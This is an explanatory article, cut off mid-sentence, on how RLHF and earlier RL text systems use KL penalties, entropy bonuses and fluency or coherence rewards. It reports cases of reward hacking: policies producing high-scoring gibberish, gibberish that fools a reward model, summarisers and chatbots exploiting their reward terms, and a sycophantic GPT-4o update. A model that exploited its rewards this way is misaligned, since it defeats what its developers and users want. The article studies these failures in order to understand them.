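# Fluency rewards, coherence rewards and KL penalties in preference-based training of language models

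## Why does a model trained only on a preference score drift into nonsense?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and generates text by drawing one token at a time. Developers first train it to predict large quantities of human writing. This gives it grammar and a good deal of knowledge, but no particular tendency to give answers that people find helpful, cheerful or brief. Preference-based training adds that tendency. People compare pieces of text, a second model learns to predict their choices and expresses the prediction as a score, and further training shifts the language model towards text that scores higher. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

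When training optimizes only a preference score, the model can drift into producing meaningless text that scores very highly. Researchers have therefore long paired the score with a coherence constraint, which is any added objective meant to keep the text realistic. It is hard to determine whether such constraints work reliably, partly because text can go wrong in more than one way.

### How human choices become a score

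In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model's actions are pieces of text, so the policy is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. It is compared with a frozen copy from before this training, called the original model here and the "reference model" in most papers.

In preference-based training, people judge answers by comparing them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe an example from a public dataset in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer. Picking the better of two answers is easier than writing an ideal one and gives steadier judgements than scoring each answer. Ziegler, Stiennon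 and colleagues (2019) first asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper that applied the method to the language model GPT-2. The ratings drifted during training because labellers adjusted to the changing samples, so the team asked them to choose the best of four texts instead.

The preference model (many papers call it a reward model) turns these choices into numbers. Developers commonly build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single score, r. They then fit the scores so that differences between them match what people chose:

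probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a three-point lead gives it a 95% chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding a hundred to every score would change no prediction. The formula also sets no upper limit on scores.

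### Sampling, scoring, adjusting

Reinforcement learning then repeats three steps. The policy produces a batch of responses, the preference model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make responses with above-average scores more probable and the rest less probable. The adjusted policy produces the next batch. The algorithm is often PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which limits the size of each adjustment but not the total change over many adjustments.

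Small advantages compound in such a loop. Suppose the odds of the model producing a strange phrase start at one in a thousand, and the phrase scores well enough that each round of training doubles them. After ten rounds, the odds are about even. This can happen without anyone reading the phrase, because the preference model has replaced the human judges inside the loop.

Developers want text that people would judge to be good, and the literature calls that judgement the gold reward. Training instead uses the preference model's score, called the proxy reward, which can be computed millions of times. This replacement causes trouble because the gold reward can begin to fall while the proxy reward is still rising. Raising the proxy reward past that point is called over-optimisation.

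The preference model is trained on comparisons between responses that come, at least at first, from the original model, and those are mostly readable. Readability therefore hardly varies within a comparison, so the labels carry very little information about how heavily to penalise unreadable text. Often nobody asks the labellers about readability at all. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge style in their text-continuation tasks and relied on a separate term for coherence and relevance. The model's scores for garbled text are therefore extrapolations, some too low and some too high.

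A preference model scores some garbled strings too high and others too low. These errors would do little harm if such strings turned up at random, but training raises the probability of whatever scores well, so the overrated strings become more common. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that gibberish optimised for a high score could outscore good reference answers, even on a preference model that led a public benchmark, whereas random strings scored poorly. This suggests that the model overrates particular kinds of gibberish, which a search can find but random sampling almost never does.

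The policy also produces far more responses during training than humans have labelled. Ziegler and colleagues had at most 60,000 human-labelled samples for a preference model and trained the policy against it for two million episodes, each one a prompt with a response. They could narrow the gap by collecting new comparisons on the policy's current output and retraining the preference model during policy training. This mattered for summaries but made little difference on the simpler style tasks.

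### What the text looks like

Samples in the same paper show this drift into nonsense. The team replaced human judgement with a classifier it had trained on Amazon reviews to tell positive from negative. The policy continued short extracts from books by 24 tokens, and its reward was the classifier's confidence that the text was positive, with nothing to keep the policy close to ordinary language.

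The paper prints two continuations for each of three extracts. One extract is about a woman's love for a man, another is a sharp retort about a dress, and in the last someone wonders whether a man was really aboard an aircraft that exploded. The original model continued them in passable fiction. The trained policy produced the same string all six times: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Its continuations scored about +8.0 on average, which corresponds to 99.97% positive on the classifier's scale.

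The six continuations show that this failure can happen, but not how often. The scorer was also a sentiment classifier rather than a model of human comparisons, and words such as "easily" may simply be common in favourable product reviews. But the mechanism does not depend on where the score comes from, because a scorer trained only on real writing has not learned to give text like "easily easily easily" a low score.

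A natural remedy for this collapse onto a single string is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over many different texts. Ziegler and colleagues tried this as well. The strings began to vary, with "Love this ride instantly" in different arrangements alongside the names Liam and Chloe, but they were still gibberish with the same mean score of about +8.0.

### Log-probability, entropy and KL divergence

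Simple arithmetic explains why variety did not help. Suppose a prompt has only two possible continuations, one sensible and one garbled, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

The log-probability of a text is the natural logarithm of its probability. It is −0.105 for the sensible continuation and −2.303 for the garbled one. Logarithms are convenient because they turn the probability of a text, which is a product over its tokens, into a sum. Log-probabilities are measured in nats, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability. The two continuations differ by 2.197 nats, so the sensible one is nine times as probable.

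Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability. It is the average of the log-probabilities with the sign reversed, each weighted by how often that text occurs:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y)

The original model's entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325 nats. An even split gives 0.693 nats, the maximum for two outcomes, and certainty gives zero.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two models. For a policy π and an original model ρ it is

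KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y) log (π(y) / ρ(y))

The KL divergence is the average gap between the two models' log-probabilities over the texts that the policy produces. It is zero when the two models agree. Developers estimate it by sampling from the policy and scoring the samples under both models. If training reverses the probabilities, so that the policy produces garbled text nine times in ten instead of one in ten, the divergence is 0.9 × 2.197 − 0.1 × 2.197, or 1.758 nats.

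| Policy's probabilities (sensible / garbled) | Entropy, in nats | KL divergence from the original model, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 (unchanged) | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.325 | 1.758 |

The unchanged policy and the reversed one have exactly the same entropy, because entropy depends only on the policy's probabilities and not on which texts have them. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that low entropy means a model's continuations are predictable to it, not that they are right. High entropy doesn't indicate quality either. In the two-outcome example, an entropy bonus on its own pushes the policy towards an even split, and so towards more garbled text than the original model produced. With a full vocabulary, entropy is highest when tokens are drawn uniformly at random.

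Ziegler and colleagues set their entropy bonus to target 30 nats, the entropy of an even spread over roughly ten trillion texts. A model could meet that target and still produce many arrangements of phrases like "Love this ride instantly".

Newer experiments support this. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, adding either an entropy reward or a penalty on KL divergence to the preference score. At a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) where the KL penalty worked well, every model with the entropy reward quickly over-optimised, however heavily they weighted the entropy reward. At a tenth of that rate, the 1-billion model trained stably with or without the entropy reward. The 2.8-billion model over-optimised at every setting they tried, even with a tighter PPO limit on single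 adjustments.

Their explanation follows from the formulas. The KL term grows as the policy drifts away from the original model, which pulls the policy back. An entropy reward grows whenever the policy's probability for a text shrinks, no matter how far the policy has drifted, so it doesn't pull the policy back. The evidence covers one task with a single run per setting, and they call their account of the mechanism correlational. Even so, the 2.8-billion-parameter model failed at every weight tested, which is hard to attribute to chance.

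### What a coherence constraint adds

A constraint that keeps text readable has to use information from outside the policy and the preference score. Three families of methods do this.

- Continued training on human text mixes ordinary next-token prediction into the preference training, so that real documents stay probable under the policy.
- A separate fluency or coherence reward adds a second score, either for text that a language model finds probable (fluency) or for sentences that fit together or fit the prompt (coherence, usually from a trained classifier).
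- A KL penalty deducts from the reward an amount proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the original model.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that most RLHF implementations use the KL penalty as of 2026. It is popular partly because it addresses two problems at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that keeping the policy near the original model keeps its language reasonable, and also keeps its outputs in the range where the preference model had training data and its scores deserve some trust.

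### Gibberish, and readable text that misses the point

"Degenerate optimisation" can mean two different failures. The text can stop being language, as it did in the sentiment samples, or it can stay readable but no longer serve the purpose people wanted it for. A constraint on readability does not directly prevent the second failure.

In *(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024), a language model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. When the researchers trained it on a preference model's score with neither a KL penalty nor a restriction to the more probable tokens, its true performance quickly dropped to zero, though its answers remained readable. For example, given 3, 3, 7 and 6 and a target of 24, it answered "6 × 3 = 18, 7 − 3 = 4, 18 + 4 = 22". The arithmetic is correct but misses the target, yet the preference model gave this answer 3.28. Another wrong answer, which ended at 23, scored 4.20,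 compared with 6.03 for a correct one. Late in training, the language model tended to settle on a few wrong answers of this sort.

Outside arithmetic, it can be hard to say whether a model's output is degenerate, because the answer can depend on whose purpose the output was meant to serve. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the summarising models, which had a KL penalty, learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The labellers preferred these copies to summaries written by people, but the researchers did not, and suspected that the labellers were using copying as a quick test of accuracy. Copying did keep the summaries accurate. The researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the model before training.

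A bug in the same project removed any such doubt. It reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced incoherent text, but it also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy kept producing natural language. The instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy soon produced only sexually explicit text.

Failures are also harder to catch when the output is readable. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that praised almost anything a user said, and that OpenAI withdrew three days after release. He reports that OpenAI's training metrics and offline benchmarks had looked good and that users in trials preferred the new version, but expert testers remarked that it "felt off".

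## How did separate fluency and coherence rewards work, and how were they gamed?

From about 2016, before preference-based training of language models became common, several groups used reinforcement learning to raise automatic scores for summaries, dialogue and simplified text. Some of their systems produced text that scored well but read badly. Some groups responded by keeping word prediction in the training, while others added a fluency or coherence reward and found that a system could exploit that too.

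### Mixing word prediction into the loss

The usual automatic score for a summary is ROUGE, which measures how much wording the summary shares with one written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the length of the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. None of these scores measures whether the sentences are grammatical.

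In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a network on 287,113 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, each with a human-written summary. They first trained it to predict the human summary word by word, then used reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article, the network wrote one summary by sampling and another by always taking the most probable next word. Training made the sampled summary more likely if it scored higher than the other one.

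The team suspected that this would raise ROUGE without making the summaries more readable. They therefore trained another version that kept the word-prediction loss (a loss is a quantity that training lowers):

L_mixed = γ L_rl + (1 − γ) L_ml

Here L_rl is the reinforcement-learning loss, L_ml is the negative log-probability of the human summary, and γ sets the balance between them. The paper uses γ = 0.9984, which gives word prediction a weight of only 0.0016. Word prediction has more influence than this weight suggests, because the two losses differ in size. L_ml adds up the negative log-probabilities of about fifty words. L_rl multiplies a similar total by the difference between two summaries' ROUGE scores, which is a small fraction when the summaries are about equally good.

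Five people then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles, without knowing which model had written which.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability (1–10) | Relevance (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE score wrote the least readable summaries. One of them, about the racing driver Jenson Button, begins well but ends "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the mixed model's summary of the same article scored 44.0. Because the mixed model was also trained on word prediction, it wrote whole, grammatical sentences, but its summary included the false statement that Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". In the article, the phrase about eleven races refers to two other drivers.

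We can learn little about repetition from these ratings, because Paulus and colleagues used a rule that stopped the models from repeating any three-word sequence when generating their final summaries.

Other groups adopted the mixed loss. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) used it with a reward based on its own study of summary metrics. The likelihood term in the mixed loss needs a human-written example for every input and doesn't score the policy's own output. It penalises garbled text only indirectly, because any probability the policy gives to garbled text is unavailable for the human summary. A separate reward scores the policy's output directly, and many such rewards need no human-written example.

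### Three hand-written terms for dialogue

Dialogue models of the period tended to answer almost anything with "I don't know", which is a fairly probable reply to most remarks. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, tried to train this habit away. They let two copies of a model talk to each other and gave each turn a reward made of three terms:

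- Ease of answering (r₁) is high when a turn is unlikely to draw a dull reply. The team wrote down eight dull replies and used a language model to work out how probable each was as a response.
- Information flow (r₂) penalises a speaker for a turn that resembles the same speaker's previous turn. It compares numerical representations of the two turns.
- Semantic coherence (r₃) adds two average log-probabilities per word: that of the new turn given the two turns before it, and that of the preceding turn given the new one.

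The backward half of the coherence term works against generic replies. "I don't know" can follow nearly any question, so it gives a model little help in guessing which question came before. The team included the coherence term because replies could otherwise earn a high reward while being ungrammatical or irrelevant. They gave it half the total weight:

r = 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃

Human judges compared the trained model with an earlier one that used a similar coherence measure only to choose among candidate replies. For whole conversations, they preferred the trained model 72% of the time and the earlier one 12% of the time. For single replies, they preferred the two almost equally, with 40% for the trained model and 36% for the earlier one.

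The trained model still repeated itself in ways the repetition penalty missed. In one simulated conversation, the speakers ask each other's name and age, answer "Daniel" and "Twelve", and then go through the same questions again. The penalty compares only each speaker's adjacent turns, which are different here, so it barely penalizes the loop. The model also tended to end its replies with a question, as in "I'm 16, why are you asking?" Li and colleagues counted this as a sign of more interactive conversation, and judges did find such replies easier to answer. It may equally be an easy way to earn the ease-of-answering reward.

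They concluded that no hand-written reward could cover everything that makes a conversation good, and that ideally the rewards would come from people.

### Learning coherence from the order of sentences

In *Learning to Extract Coherent Summary via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and Hu (2018) trained a coherence scorer on sentences from news articles. Each training example held a sentence, the sentence that followed it, and another sentence from nearby in the same article. The scorer learned to give the actual next sentence a higher score than the other one, on a scale from −1 to 1. On new articles it picked the actual next sentence 71.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

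Their summariser copied whole sentences out of an article, so grammar within a sentence was never at risk. The danger was a summary that opened with "That's according to one researcher" and left the reader wondering what "that" was. The reward added coherence to a weighted mix of ROUGE scores:

reward = ROUGE mix + λ × (sum of coherence scores for neighbouring sentences)

The result depended heavily on λ. At 1.0 and at 0.1, ROUGE fell rapidly and the summariser eventually selected consecutive, uninformative sentences. The scorer rewarded such sequences because it had been built to recognise adjacent sentences in an article. At 0.005, the ROUGE reward dominated and the coherence rewards dropped to about zero. Of the four values tried, only 0.01 allowed both rewards to rise.

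The relative sizes of the two rewards help explain this narrow range. The ROUGE mix is roughly 0.54 at the final model's scores. Three well-matched pairs of sentences could add almost 3 at λ = 1.0, almost 0.3 at 0.1, and at most 0.03 at 0.01. Even at λ = 0.1, coherence could add more to the reward than any ROUGE improvement the summariser was likely to find.

Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Coherent and Cohesive Long-form Text Generation*, applied the idea to a model that wrote its own sentences. Given the first five sentences of a hotel or business review, the model wrote the next five. They trained two scorers. The coherence scorer scored how well the new passage as a whole fitted the opening. It learned to tell the real continuation from continuations of other reviews and from versions with the sentences in the wrong order. The cohesion scorer scored how well each sentence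 fitted the one before it. It learned to tell real next sentences from mismatched ones and from sentences with scrambled words.

These scorers tested only part of what makes writing good. The coherence scorer represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors, so scrambling the words inside a sentence left its score unchanged. The cohesion scorer accounted for word order, but on hotel reviews its best version ranked the true next sentence above 100 false ones only 12% of the time. Cho and colleagues weighted the two rewards equally and continued to train the policy on word prediction while training on them, to keep it producing sentences that were likely to be grammatical.

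### Language models as judges of fluency

Fluency rewards rely on a language model's probability for the text, which researchers often express as perplexity. For a text of T tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token | the tokens before it))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, so a designer can reward negative perplexity, average log-probability or probability itself. All three rank texts of equal length the same way, but they differ in how severely they penalize a very improbable token, which matters when fluency is weighed against other rewards.

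The competition usually takes the form of a weighted sum. *Sentence Simplification with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) added together rewards for simplicity, for keeping the meaning of the source, and for fluency, with the fluency part coming from a language model trained on simple sentences. Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, used a similar sum to rewrite text in another style, for instance to turn "the pizza was rather bland" into "the pizza was quite delicious". They scored every token separately:

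reward = 2.0 × style + 1.0 × content + 0.5 × fluency

The style part of the reward applies only to the tokens that a classifier relies on most to judge style. It equals the classifier's probability that the whole sentence has the target style, minus 0.5. The content part applies to the other tokens. It scores each short word sequence around a token +1 if the sequence appears at about the same place in the source and −1 if it does not, then averages the scores. The fluency part is the language model's probability for the token.

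An example with invented probabilities shows how the parts trade off. The token "was" belongs to five short sequences, of which three ("was", "pizza was" and "the pizza was") occur in the source, so its content score is (3 − 2) / 5 = 0.2. The language model gives it a probability of 0.4. For "delicious", suppose the language model gives the word a probability of 0.1 and the classifier gives the sentence a 95% probability of being positive. If the policy instead writes "the pizza was quite love", the language model gives "love" a probability of only 0.001, but the classifier's probability rises to 98%.

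| Token | Style part | Content part | Fluency part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "was" | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| "delicious" | 0.90 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| "love" in its place | 0.96 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.96 |

The ungrammatical word scores higher. Informative words are rarely very probable even when they are grammatical, so choosing an ungrammatical one loses little fluency reward. Raw probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a million also differ by less than 0.001, whereas their logarithms differ by 6.9 nats. This does not prove that the real system went wrong, and human raters judged its output more fluent than that of the models its training started from. But Upadhyay and colleagues chose the weights by judgement, and other weights would have ranked some sentences differently.

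These systems combined a fluency or coherence reward with ROUGE, a style classifier, a reward for matching word sequences, or hand-written reward terms, rather than with a model of human preferences. They are therefore indirect evidence about preference-based training. The policy searches for high-scoring text in the same way in both cases, but a preference model may make different mistakes from a word-overlap count.

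### Probable text can be repetitive or generic

A fluency reward assumes that more probable text is better, but research on generation shows that this fails for the most probable text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) compared ways of choosing words from a trained language model. Methods that search for the most probable text produced repetition and overly generic language, and one of them, beam search, got stuck in a loop. Sampling from the model's full range of words instead produced improbable text, including an invented word, "umidauda", apparently for a species of bird.

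Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, traced part of the problem to standard word-prediction training, which they found produces models that give too much probability to repeated sequences and frequent words, compared with human writing. A fluency scorer built from such a model will overrate the same sequences and words. Reinforcement learning against that scorer also searches for probable text, so it can be expected to produce them.

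Repetition raises the fluency reward because a sentence becomes easy to predict once it has appeared. Suppose a ten-word sentence has an average log-probability of −3 per word, which is a perplexity of about 20. If the policy repeats the sentence and the words of the copy average −0.5, the average over all twenty words rises to −1.75 and the perplexity falls below 6, although the text has become worse.

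Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021) had to deal with several exploits of this kind in *The Summary Loop*. They trained a version of GPT-2 to summarise news without any example summaries. A coverage model received the article with up to 15 keywords blanked out and used the summary to predict the missing words. The more the summary helped, the higher the coverage score. A second copy of GPT-2, tuned on news, supplied a fluency score that was usually between 0 and 1. The total reward was five times the coverage score plus the fluency score.

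The fluency score partly measured how conventional a text was. Among headlines written by people, "Carlos Ghosn will appear in public for the first time since his arrest" scored 0.75, while "Henry's Monaco recruit giant Brazilian Naldo for relegation scrap" scored 0.16, though it is normal on a sports page.

During training, the summariser repeated itself and left sentences unfinished. At one point it wrote every summary in the form "X talks with Y about the Z", filling the gaps with names and keywords from the article. These summaries were fluent and their keywords earned some of the coverage reward, but they were often false. The fluency reward did not prevent this behaviour. Laban and colleagues added rules that subtracted 2 points whenever a summary repeated a three-word sequence, lacked an ending, or shared a word in the same position with more than half of the last 100 summaries. A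 typical finished summary earned about 2.6 points in total, so breaking one rule removed most of the reward. In the final models, between 2% and 5% of summaries still broke each rule.

The same paper offers a check on the fluency score. One of its authors labelled 200 summaries from each of three systems without knowing which system had produced each summary. Only the Summary Loop was trained using the fluency score.

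| System | Fluency score | Ungrammatical summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer-Generator with coverage | 0.508 | 7% |
| Bottom-Up | 0.538 | 15% |
| Summary Loop | 0.627 | 18% |

Ranking the systems by fluency score reverses their ranking by grammar. Summaries written by people scored 0.612, slightly below the Summary Loop's. Three systems are too few to establish a rule, and copying may explain part of the pattern. The Pointer-Generator copied stretches of 25 words on average, compared with about 8 for the Summary Loop, so more of its grammar came from journalists. Still, anyone relying on the fluency score would have picked the system with the most ungrammatical sentences. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their score encourages likely sequences of words, which are not necessarily grammatical.

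### Frozen scorers and retrained ones

The Summary Loop kept its coverage and fluency models fixed throughout training because the team worried that, if they kept learning, they and the summariser might "coordinate and cheat". But the flaws in a fixed scorer don't change either, so a policy that trains against it for long enough can learn to exploit them.

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *Keep it Simple*, ran into this when they trained GPT-2 to rewrite news paragraphs in simpler English. Their fluency reward again began with a frozen language model, and they warn that a generator can learn to exploit the flaws of such a scorer, for example by altering capitalisation. As a remedy they added a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell real paragraphs from generated ones. It worked as follows:

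1. The system stored each generated paragraph with the label 0 and each original news paragraph with the label 1.
2. When the store held 2,000 paragraphs, the discriminator trained on 90% of them for five rounds.
3. The system tested the version from each round on the remaining 10% and kept the best one.
4. Until the next update, the discriminator's probability that a paragraph was real formed part of the fluency reward.

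If the generator adopts an odd trick, the trick appears in the next batch of labelled examples, and the discriminator can learn to detect it. This also addresses much of the earlier worry about cheating, because the discriminator is trained to detect the generator's output and isn't rewarded for helping the generator.

However, the discriminator learns any difference between real and generated paragraphs, even one unrelated to fluency. In this project, the real examples were the original news paragraphs, and the generator's task was to write something simpler. The discriminator could therefore use simplicity to identify generated paragraphs, and its reward could discourage the simplification that the training was meant to produce.

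Two further choices made the rewards harder to game. The language-model score stopped rising once the rewrite was as probable per word as the original, so making the text any blander earned no extra reward. The score fell to zero when the rewrite's average log-probability per word was 1.3 nats below the original's, which makes each word about 3.7 times less probable on average. The team also multiplied the rewards for fluency, simplicity and preserved meaning instead of adding them, so high scores elsewhere could not make up for bad grammar. If two rewards are 1 and fluency is 0.05, the average of all three is 0.68 but their product is 0.05.

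The simplicity reward nonetheless shows the usual gap between a proxy and the quality it is meant to measure. The reward used the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, a readability score that the final model lowered in 100% of test paragraphs. Lexile, a readability measure not used in training, improved in only 72%. Professional editors' simplifications improved Flesch–Kincaid in 87% of cases and Lexile in 79%, so the model outperformed them only on the measure it was trained on.

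### Choosing the weights and testing the terms

A combined reward has to put different kinds of measurements on one scale, and none of these papers derives its weights from a principle. Wu and Hu tried four values and found one that worked. Upadhyay and colleagues chose theirs by judgement.

The results are also hard to judge, because the automatic measures available for testing resemble those used for training. *How Not to Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, a 2016 study by Chia-Wei Liu and colleagues, had shown how little such measures can be trusted in dialogue evaluation. Paulus and colleagues cite it when they warn that a system can raise its ROUGE score without becoming more readable or relevant. Li and colleagues cite it to explain why they did not evaluate with perplexity or with BLEU, another word-overlap score. Yet one of their own tests was very close to what they had rewarded. They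 measured how long simulated conversations lasted before a speaker gave one of eight dull replies or repeated an earlier turn.

Researchers can get better evidence about a single term from an ablation, in which they retrain the system without that term and compare the results. In *Keep it Simple*, removing the fluency reward produced text such as "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone — 3,000 days on. The of.." Short sentences lower the Flesch–Kincaid grade, so the model scattered full stops through the paragraph. Removing the reward for preserved meaning gave readable text that left out facts, including the name of the planet. Laban and colleagues report that each removal made at least one evaluation measure worse. But they removed the fluency reward as a whole, so the comparison doesn't show how much the retrained discriminator added to the frozen language model.

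The coherence reward made almost no difference to the ROUGE-1 score of Wu and Hu's summariser, which was 41.25 without it and 40.95 with it, but human readers preferred the summaries produced with it. Three volunteers compared summaries of 50 articles, giving the better one rank 1 and the worse one rank 2, with ties allowed. With the reward, the average rank improved from 1.325 to 1.092 on coherence and from 1.492 to 1.209 on overall quality. The volunteers also found the summaries slightly more informative, which suggests that ROUGE didn't capture some of the improvement. Wu and Hu had already fixed λ at its best value, so these results show what a well-tuned coherence reward can add, but not whether the reward is safe at other weights.

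Cho and colleagues trained versions with the cohesion reward, the coherence reward, or both. On hotel reviews, BLEU-3 (overlap of sequences up to three words long) was 0.38 with neither reward, 0.46 with cohesion alone, 0.44 with coherence alone and 0.44 with both. Adding the coherence reward to the cohesion reward therefore did not improve BLEU-3. Some of the gain over the starting model may come from the extra training on word prediction that accompanied the rewards.

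People judged only the version with both rewards, and they mildly preferred it to the starting model. On coherence, they chose it 37% of the time and the starting model 32%, and were otherwise neutral. These figures exclude judges who preferred the model's text to human text more than 40% of the time, because the team considered them probable spammers.

Other systems lack this kind of evidence. The Summary Loop paper argues, plausibly, that a summariser rewarded only for coverage would have no incentive to write good English, but it reports no model trained that way. As Cho and colleagues point out, Li and colleagues didn't ablate their three dialogue rewards either. Their closest test was a comparison with their earlier model, but the new model added two rewards and also trained on whole simulated conversations, so either change could have contributed to its 72% preference rate.

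## How did the first preference-tuned GPT-2 keep its text coherent?

Ziegler and colleagues kept GPT-2's text coherent mainly with a KL penalty, an idea they took from two projects led by Natasha Jaques, one on melodies and one on chatbots. They did not use a fluency scorer or a coherence classifier like those that summarisation and dialogue researchers had been building.

### A melody model and its frozen copy

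Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Tutor*, began with a small network that had learned from 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its melodies wandered, and 63.3% of its notes were part of excessive repetition. The team turned some textbook rules of composition into a reward, such as staying in key, starting on the home note, and playing and repeating short motifs. They considered these rules an incomplete measure of good music, so they wanted the network to keep most of what it had learned from real songs.

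Earlier systems, including Li and colleagues' dialogue model, had used a pretrained network only as a starting point, and reinforcement learning could then overwrite it. Jaques and her co-authors kept a frozen copy and trained the other network to maximise

average reward / c − KL(π, ρ)

where π is the network in training and ρ is the frozen copy. Multiplying everything by c gives "reward − c × KL", so c sets how much reward each nat of drift costs. Engineers call this approach KL control.

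The team tried two learning algorithms based on this objective and a simpler version that added the frozen copy's log-probability to the reward. All three almost eliminated excessive repetition, and listeners who compared pairs of melodies rated all three above the original network. The simpler version did about as well as the better of the two KL algorithms.

Without any term for the frozen copy, the network lost what it had learned from the songs. The frozen copy gave the network's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, about what it would give to notes drawn at random from the 38 options. Listeners did not rate this version, so the study doesn't show how much the frozen copy contributed to their enjoyment.

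A high probability under the frozen copy did not guarantee good melodies either. Of the trained versions, the one using the other KL algorithm produced the melodies with the highest probability under the frozen copy, yet 28.7% of its notes were out of key, compared with 0.1% for the original network. It also tended to produce runs of repeated notes, which had a high probability under the original network.

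A second experiment, on molecules written as strings of characters, had a similar problem. The reward favoured valid, drug-like molecules that would be easy to make. At first the model could exploit it by writing "N" repeatedly or producing long carbon chains, so the team added penalties for both. The final model wrote valid molecules 35.8% of the time, up from 30.3%, but their average drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417. Jaques and colleagues explain that the model tended to write simple, carbon-heavy molecules, which scored well on other parts of the reward. The KL penalty did little to discourage them because the original network already gave carbon a high probability.

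### Cheerful chatbots

The later project applied KL control to conversation. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies. They based the reward on signs that a person was enjoying the conversation, such as positive sentiment, longer chats and the number of times the user typed "ha", rather than asking users to score every reply. They also rewarded the chatbot for asking questions, though they recognised that a model could easily exploit this.

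A model trained without the KL penalty exploited its reward. It asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" Models with the penalty wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. Paid testers chatted with each version and rated it on a seven-point scale. Fluency averaged about 2.4 for two versions without the penalty and between 3.2 and 3.7 for the three versions with it. Overall quality averaged about 1.9 without the penalty and between 2.3 and 2.6 with it, which is still low.

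In a footnote, Jaques and colleagues add that the trained models drew more positive reactions from users than the pretrained model but did not get better quality ratings. The penalty limited the damage from an imperfect reward, but the reward still did not measure good conversation.

The KL penalty may also have helped for a reason unrelated to fluency. These models learned from a fixed set of past conversations and could not try out new replies during training. Their learning method tends to overestimate the value of replies that the data barely cover, and the penalty steers the model away from such replies. A follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), again combined KL control with deliberately pessimistic value estimates. In tests with 80 users, its method significantly outperformed existing methods for learning from fixed data.

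### Choosing among four continuations

Ziegler and colleagues replaced these hand-written rewards with a preference model. They used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and, for the style tasks, first trained it further on a collection of books. They also lowered its sampling temperature to 0.7, which shifts probability towards tokens that are already likely and improves sample quality. The "original model" in their penalty includes both changes, so it was already better at continuing a story than GPT-2 as released.

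A labeller saw an extract from a book and four possible continuations. In the sentiment task, the instructions asked for the most "positive and happy" one, and in the other task for the most "vividly descriptive" one. The preference model gave each continuation a score r, and the scores implied a probability for each choice:

probability that the labeller picks b = e^r(b) / (e^r(1) + e^r(2) + e^r(3) + e^r(4))

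With two options, this is the same as the pairwise formula for comparing A and B. Training minimised the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labeller's choice. If all four scores are equal, that probability is 0.25 and the loss is 1.386. Raising the chosen continuation's score by one point increases the probability to 0.475 and lowers the loss to 0.744.

The team then rescaled the scores so that the original model's continuations had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of +2 therefore meant two standard deviations above that average, whatever the task. The rescaling matters because the penalty deducts points of score for each nat of drift.

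### The combined reward

Ziegler and colleagues trained the policy on this reward:

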